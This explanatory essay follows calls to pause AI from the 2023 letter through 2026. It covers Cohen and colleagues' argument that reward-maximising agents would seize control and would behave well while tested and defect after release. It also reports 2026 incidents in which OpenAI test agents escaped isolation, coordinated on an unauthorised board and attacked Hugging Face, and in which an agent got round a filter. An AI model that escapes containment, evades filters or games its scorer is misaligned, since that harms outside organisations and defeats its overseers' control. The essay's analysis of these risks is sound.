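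The signatories were also not predicting doom by signing, since the Future of Life Institute's letter included no probability that people would lose control. Much of the gap that WIRED noticed was between what the signatories thought and what the public took the letter to mean. The signatories bear some responsibility for that gap, because several of them signed to attract attention and could have guessed which lines would attract it.

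Many signatories disagreed more with the pause itself, the letter's one clear demand, and some thought it was impossible or mistaken. They signed to express concern about the pace of AI, which everyone who contributed to the study shared. Counting signatures as votes for a moratorium would therefore have overestimated its support among experts, at least near the top of the list.

Some people who shared the concern did not sign, so a missing signature did not necessarily mean a lack of concern. Baldi's colleagues Padhraic Smyth and Sameer Singh both told Murray that researchers do not understand what large language models can do, and both worried that people would rely on them too much. Singh had spent five or six years studying how to interpret such models and thought their rapid adoption could have "catastrophic consequences". Smyth signed the letter, but Singh did not, because he found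 too few concrete dangers and workable plans in it.

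## From a pause to proof of safety, July 2023 to late 2026

On 25 July 2023, four months after the pause letter called for a six-month halt, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee what he thought the law should require of AI developers. He did not mention the letter or a pause in his written statement, which CHAI reprinted as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the letter, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified beside him.

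Russell asked for the rule that he said already covers nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. A provider must show that its product meets stated safety criteria before selling it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." He had wanted such a rule since April, but now he had to say what the criteria would be. He conceded that he couldn't do so for the worst dangers, because nobody knew how to write a criterion that would bar only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to recognise the earlier systems that lead to them. If he was right, the letter's threshold at GPT-4 was a guess, as any similar threshold would be.

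Governments also could not prescribe a safe AI design the way they do for nuclear reactors. Russell compared training methods such as human feedback to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

Russell therefore proposed a list of things that no system on the market would be allowed to do, including copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real people. A provider whose system did any of these would have to withdraw it at once and might pay a fine. Four days earlier, the big AI companies had promised the White House only to "give significant attention" to such behaviour. Russell said his rules were necessary for safety but not sufficient, and he expected them to push developers to research how to make their systems predictable.

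Withdrawing a product works well against defamation because it ends the harm, but a provider can't recall a program that has already copied itself to somebody else's computer. Russell tried to cover this with a duty to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies. He did not explain how that would work on a copy the system had made to avoid being shut down.

Only one of his proposals applied to the training stage. He wanted governments to license developers and to register hardware, software and "possibly" large training runs. He played down the burden by pointing out that a restaurant in the United States needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open there every year.

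*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" that December, went further and called for developers to prove before release that a system would not cross these red lines. That spring, Russell had doubted that anyone could do this for a language model that nobody understands. He also wanted every copy of an open-source model to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he noted that it is "trivially easy" to strip the safety training out of such models, and someone who can do that can probably remove the shutdown code too.

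He proposed using hardware to stop people from evading the rules. Computers could start by refusing any program without a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, much as web browsers already check signatures. Eventually each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the chip could check quickly before running the program. Computer scientists have known how to do this since the 1990s for narrow properties, such as a program never accessing another program's memory, but nobody has a formal definition of "does not help a terrorist" for a chip to check.

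### When the six months ran out

The six months ended in late September 2023 without a pause. Tegmark, who had never expected an immediate pause, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies' executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Gizmodo ran the headline *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI? It Didn't Work*. Tegmark still considered the letter a success because it had brought its concerns into the mainstream, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. Axios similarly argued that the organisers had failed to win a pause but had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Public unease grew that year, though nobody can separate the letter's effect from the effects of ChatGPT and the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May.

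At least one company was probably training a model of the kind the letter was aimed at. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Russell cited it to the senators as a project meant to create far more powerful systems. Epoch AI later estimated the training compute of the largest version at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. The blogger at Planned Obsolescence now looks wrong to have thought that OpenAI might be the only company able to train anything larger than GPT-4 in those months.

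OpenAI seems to have kept within the letter's limit without agreeing to it. It did not announce until May 2024 that it had begun training its next frontier model, which fits Altman's denial in April 2023 that it was training a successor to GPT-4. It released GPT-5 in August 2025. Russell had read Altman's support for strict government criteria as agreement with the letter, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Two years later it was still asking for federal rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

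Russell had praised China's draft rules for demanding true output, and he expected them to force companies to withdraw their products. In the final version, published in July 2023, the government relaxed this requirement. It asked providers only to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable, and it exempted research that did not reach the public. Within weeks, Chinese companies opened their chatbots to everyone.

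On 19 September 2023, in the week of the six-month reviews, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The promise was a voluntary version of the letter's general rule, and Anthropic would judge its own compliance.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

In April 2024 three signatories of the letter, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell, published a proposal in Science with Noam Kolt and Michael Cohen, a research fellow at CHAI who led the work. They wanted a ban on building certain systems, whereas Russell's Senate proposals had been mainly about release.

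Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, wrote that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to make them. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent that pursues reward over months or years.

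The proposed ban singles out these systems because of an argument about incentives. If people can withhold an agent's reward, an agent that only maximises reward does better by removing their control, provided that it can. Whether this holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose an agent earns one point on each day that its overseers approve of its work, which is nine days in ten. It could also seize control of the scoring system, which would mean 30 days without points and then a point every day. Over *T* days, the agent would earn 0.9*T* points from honest work and *T* − 30 from seizing control, so seizing control is better only if it plans more than 300 days ahead. If the attempt has a 95 percent chance of success and the agent earns nothing when it fails, the threshold rises to 570 days. Below a 90 percent chance, seizing control is never better. The danger therefore requires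 both long-term planning and great ability, which is why the proposed ban covers only agents that have both.

A reward maximiser treats a person reaching for its off switch only as an obstacle. The robot in the off-switch game behaves differently because it learns something about its goal from the person's action.

Cohen explained the assumptions behind the argument in an interview with the Center for AI Policy in September 2024. The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming theories about the world and will gather information when the benefit justifies the effort. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would count as success, that testing this would not take enormous resources, and that a takeover is possible. Cohen thought the assumption about tampering much less plausible for humans, since many people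 would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, but he could not say what in human psychology makes the difference. A sceptic could object that if the human brain learns partly from rewards and still cares about the world outside, a trained machine might too.

Cohen and colleagues argued that testing would probably fail to separate dangerous advanced AI agents from safe ones. To learn whether an agent would escape, testers would have to give it a real chance to, and it might take the chance. If the chance were fake, an agent clever enough to notice would have reason to behave until somebody deployed it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) compares this to people's behavior in job interviews, and adds that an agent could act harmlessly until some date after its release. Cohen feared that hundreds of papers might show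 such tests working on the best agents of the day, yet be irrelevant to the first agent that could tell it was being tested.

More test conversations help testers catch rare failures, but they don't help against a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it.

Much would remain legal. Cohen worried little about systems that only imitate people, since he thought that even a very good imitation would not act in radically superhuman ways. But in 2023 Russell had thought imitation dangerous enough, because a machine might copy human goals. Cohen also considered an agent acceptable if its goal ended when a sealed room was opened, so that nothing outside the room mattered to it. He called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating text.

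Cohen admitted that the boundary would be crude. Lawmakers would write a legal definition that used training compute and lists of dangerous abilities as stand-ins for capability. He expected the ban to stop some harmless systems and didn't think anyone could draw a tight line in time. The ban would end when scientists had a way to be confident that such agents were safe. As a smaller step, he suggested making companies reveal more about their safety tests.

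Hadfield's name on the paper is surprising, because in May 2023 she had played down the idea of a rogue AI with its own goals. She may have changed her mind, or she may have thought that people shouldn't build systems they can't test, regardless of how likely a disaster was. The proposal's mandatory reporting is close to the registry she had wanted.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute called for a halt again on 22 October 2025, with a statement seeking a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Akhil counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, about twice as many as the pause letter has collected since 2023. Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari and Russell signed both the statement and the pause letter.

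Russell's description of the statement was milder than its text. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he says in the institute's announcement, which its website now dates to March 2026 (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*). He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the same statement an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions fit, because a ban that ends when developers can show safety is also a safety requirement. As in 2023, Russell emphasised the safety requirement, but he left out the statement's condition of public support, which no safety test could satisfy.

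The table shows how the request changed over two and a half years.

| Request | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Russell's Senate statements, July and December 2023 | Release of systems that don't meet safety criteria | When the developer shows that the system meets them |
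| Cohen and colleagues, April 2024 | Building of highly capable long-term planning agents | When science can confirm that they are safe |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and strong public support |

The later requests drop the oddest feature of the pause letter, a fixed term that might end before anything had become safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the pause letter as a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the new statement as a way to build consensus. The time frame let anyone check in September 2023 that there had been no pause, whereas nobody can say when a developer begins to violate a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and a company discovers that about a system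 only after training it. The 2023 letter set its limit by naming an existing model.

The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but people who reject unregulated development may still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

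### Russell and Musk in court

Russell next testified about the race between laboratories in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a charity to a business. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, according to SecurityWeek. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge had ruled that he could not discuss extinction or catastrophe. On 4 May 2026 he spoke instead about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", as quoted in eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026).

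Russell also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a "very big advantage" and an increasing lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had argued that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. Both claims can be true if the winner can control its system, but a company that believes Russell's claim has a strong reason not to pause.

The pause letter came up earlier in the trial, during Musk's testimony. OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed that he was setting up xAI when he signed it. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). This was true, and it supports critics who thought that signing required no sacrifice from him. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU's *Live updates*).

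### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer stop for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Matthew Barnett had argued in 2023 that only a clear leader has room to slow down, and Anthropic now made this its policy. The promise had lasted less than two and a half years, which supports Russell's low opinion of voluntary codes that cost companies money.

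In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

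Both companies then stopped part of their work:

- OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
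- In September, after an agent in training had got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a wider pause. It covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press connected this pause with agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

OpenAI set no end date for the September pause and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. After an accident, OpenAI had imposed on itself roughly what the drafters asked for in 2023.

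In July, employees of AI laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman said that he agreed and would match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

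### What 2026 did to the arguments of 2023

Sébastien Bubeck's opinion that the big companies would not all stop unless governments intervened still holds, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped separately, for different periods, while others carried on. Russell's explanation that "It's all about the money" needs qualifying, because OpenAI gave up valuable training time and a planned release without an order from any government. By then, however, its agents had attacked outsiders, and both a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating, so stopping was in its own interest as well as cautious.

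Andrew Ng saw no realistic risk of AI escaping for at least decades. Three years later, AI agents escaped in the ordinary sense of getting out of the environment meant to hold them. They did not take lasting control of anything, and OpenAI contained them once it noticed, so Russell's fear of losing control for good remains untested.

Reid Hoffman and Yann LeCun had wanted to learn from real harm first, and the events of 2026 partly support them. The first serious accidents were survivable, and the companies changed their practices afterwards. But this depended on the agents being weak enough to stop. Russell had told the senators that language models planned badly because they could not deliberate at length before answering and had no memory beyond the conversation, and he warned that many groups were working on these limits. Measurements by METR suggest how quickly the limits eased. METR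 estimates that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. For a model it tested in March 2026, its estimate was at least 16 hours, and it considers its tests unreliable beyond that length.

The attack on Hugging Face also tests the argument in Science. The agents misbehaved during a test, so testing did uncover a dangerous tendency, which Cohen and colleagues had thought unlikely with sufficiently capable agents. Perhaps these agents were not capable enough to hide it. But the testers discovered it by giving the agents a way to reach a real company, which is one of the two ways of failing that the paper describes. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This is uncomfortably similar to Cohen's agent investigating where its reward comes from, although looking into a scorer is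 much less serious than seizing it.

Cohen's "unholy hybrid" has changed too. In 2024 he could treat chatbots as imitators with a small amount of weak reinforcement learning added. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic considered the reinforcement learning part of training risky enough to pause.

These incidents happened during testing and training, before Russell's release rule would have applied. Only a limit on development, such as the letter's or the one in Science, would have covered them. The letter's threshold would have been no use by then, since every leading model had long passed GPT-4.

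### When the letter's demands became law

Governments never imposed the moratorium, but they did adopt some of the other measures the letter listed, mostly years after the proposed six months had ended. In late September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

| What the drafters wanted | What governments did | Date |
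|---|---|---|
| Public money for safety research | Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute | April 2023 |
| Tracking of very large training runs | The United States required companies to report them | October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| New authorities for AI | The EU set up its AI Office | 2024 |
| Oversight of the most capable models | The EU required their developers to assess and reduce serious risks | August 2025 |
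| Liability for harm | The EU extended strict product liability to software, including AI | From December 2026 |
| Independent audits | Illinois passed a law that requires them | Signed July 2026, due from 2028 |

American states passed most of the other regulation. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Hadfield had wanted a national registry, but only New York has adopted one.

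On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It seems like a weaker version of the shared safety protocols the letter called for, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Russell had asked the Senate to make developers prove that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it, but none of these laws does so. The closest requirement is the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk uses, which the Future of Life Institute used as a template in April 2023. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of them will now apply in December 2027, more than four and a half years after the pause letter.
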